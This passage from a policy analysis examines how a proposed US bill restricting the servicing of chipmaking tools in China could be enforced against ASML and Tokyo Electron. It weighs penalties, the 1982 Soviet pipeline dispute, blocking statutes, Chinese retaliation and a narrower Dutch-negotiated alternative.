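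This would be easier to enforce than the FDPR, because the company receiving the order would be in California. ASML might use Gigaphoton's Japanese lasers for its Chinese customers, but it would still need modules from Connecticut, and the scanner would still contain chips that bring it under the FDPR. ASML also needs American lasers for the scanners it sells to everyone else, so losing Cymer's cooperation would hurt it more than losing a few Chinese fabs.

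Tokyo Electron has no single American supplier as important to it as Cymer is to ASML. Its etchers and deposition machines need parts such as radio-frequency generators, which power the plasma, and Japanese companies make these too. The April and June texts direct officials to consider controls on such generators, along with electrostatic chucks and the light sources for scanners. Replacing every American part would take Tokyo Electron time, since it would have to test each substitute with each customer's recipes. But over several years it could replace them more easily than ASML could, and an aggressive rule would give it a reason to start doing so.

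Controls on parts don't cover an engineer who arrives with only a laptop. To cover such visits, the later texts point to General Prohibition 10, an existing US rule against handling (which includes servicing) a controlled item if you know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. BIS used the same rule in May 2025 to warn companies about Huawei's Ascend chips.

The rule fits a smuggled machine well but is harder to apply to a scanner that ASML lawfully sold to SMIC in 2021, because there may have been no violation. The Commerce Department would probably have to write a new servicing rule and argue that the scanner is now subject to US jurisdiction. ASML would have little chance of overturning such a rule in a US court, because the bill applies an existing provision that shields export controls from most ordinary judicial review.

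Remote support would be the hardest part to police, because an ASML specialist in Veldhoven can look at a machine's data and tell a technician in Shanghai what to adjust without anything passing through customs. BIS would depend mostly on ASML's own records, such as logins to its diagnostic system, software downloads and engineers' timesheets. Those records are probably enough to show whether ASML as a company has stopped providing support, but they would not show whether a former employee was giving advice over WeChat. BIS also can't inspect an SMIC fab without Chinese cooperation.

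### Penalties for an allied company

The later versions require BIS to write personally to the heads of foreign toolmakers, explaining their obligations and the penalties under US export law. A deliberate violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil fine of up to about $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a €60 million scanner, that would be up to €120 million. The fine for one repair would be much smaller, but each visit could count as a separate violation.

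In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay BIS a $300 million fine under the FDPR for selling foreign-made drives to Huawei. But Seagate is run from California, and no allied government was telling it to ignore the rule.

The heaviest penalty, an order cutting a company off from all American goods and technology, isn't credible against ASML. Intel, Micron and TSMC's Arizona fabs all need ASML's scanners and engineers, so the order would damage American chipmaking within months. Fines and the refusal of licences for particular parts are much more credible, and they would probably be enough. ASML has factories, staff and major customers in the United States, and risking them for its repair business in China would be reckless. It would most likely comply unless the Dutch government forbade it to.

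### The Soviet pipeline, 1982

Allied governments have forbidden companies to comply with American export controls before. In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan stopped American companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign companies using American technology under licence. The extended ban covered contracts that European companies had already signed.

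The Europeans refused to go along with the ban. Britain used a law protecting its companies from foreign trade rules to order several of them to ignore it. France ordered Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan company, to deliver its compressors. Washington responded by cutting off Dresser France and several other suppliers from American goods, but deliveries continued. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November 1982, after the allies agreed to work on a common policy for trade with the Soviet bloc. The pipeline was carrying gas to Western Europe by 1984.

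In one of the court cases, Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, had agreed to supply geophones (instruments that detect vibrations in the ground) for use in the Soviet Union and then refused to deliver them because of the American ban. In September 1982 a court in The Hague ruled that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale under international law and ordered Sensor to deliver. A Chinese customer could try the same argument against ASML, although ASML's contracts may well contain clauses for this situation.

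The precedent shows that an extraterritorial ban can fail when allied governments order their companies to defy it, but it doesn't show that the MATCH Act would fail. The pipeline's European suppliers had only one project to finish, they had some American turbine parts in stock, and a French company could make more. ASML needs American lasers and modules every week. The European governments in 1982 also wanted the gas. The Dutch government wants to protect ASML's sales and its own authority, but it agrees that some of the scanners are a security risk, so it has less reason to order ASML to keep servicing SMIC's 7 nm lines.

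The European Union has a blocking statute that forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. It could extend the statute to cover the MATCH Act. But when the United States restored its sanctions on Iran in 2018, large companies such as the French oil group Total left Iran anyway, because they feared losing access to the United States more than they feared a European fine.

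### Chinese retaliation

Since 2021, a Chinese blocking rule has allowed Chinese companies to sue anyone who harms them by complying with foreign measures that Beijing has declared unjustified. If ASML stopped its repairs, the chipmakers whose machines its local staff had serviced could sue it in Chinese courts.

Beijing's stronger form of retaliation is to restrict supplies. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers in several countries soon ran short of simple chips. In November, about seven weeks after it had intervened, the Dutch government suspended its order. ASML's wafer stages use rare-earth magnets, and China refines most of the world's rare earths. A similar response to a servicing ban could therefore hurt ASML directly,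 and Japanese carmakers would also have reason to worry.

China's threat of retaliation is more credible against the Netherlands or Japan than against the United States, because they are smaller and China could punish one without the other. The allies might therefore prefer to let Washington impose the rule. ASML could then tell its Chinese customers that it had no choice, and the Dutch government could tell Beijing that it had opposed the law. The Dutch would give up some of the sovereignty they say they are defending, but they might face less retaliation than if they imposed a ban themselves.

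### A negotiated rule

The other option is for the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their own rules before the deadline. All versions of the bill accept allied controls that have "the same practical effect" as American ones, so a Dutch rule would not need to copy the American text. The Dutch government could deny the licences it already requires for parts and software at SMIC's advanced fabs, and extend the requirement to engineers' visits and remote support, while still letting ASML service scanners that make 28 nm chips.

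A rule this narrow would cost ASML much less than the full bill. If ASML earns about €800 million a year from servicing and upgrades in China, all of it from the 350 or so immersion scanners there, the 29 to 58 scanners that SMIC needs for its advanced chips would bring in roughly €70–130 million. That is 1% to 3% of the sales that Morningstar considers at risk. The €800 million figure is a guess, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten or more to change the comparison.

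Washington might reject such a compromise, because SMIC could move its work or its spare parts to the building next door. The Dutch could address part of this concern by requiring ASML to report which scanner receives each laser module and wafer stage. ASML could then check the serial numbers at its next visit, but only if it is still allowed to visit.

The June amendment would make a quiet agreement easier, because it lets US officials keep their certifications to Congress confidential. An ally could stop issuing certain licences without announcing it, and Beijing would have less of a public decision to retaliate against. This might appeal to Japan, which has avoided naming China in its export rules. The Dutch government has rejected the bill so strongly in public that it would have more trouble explaining at home why ASML's engineers had stopped going to SMIC.
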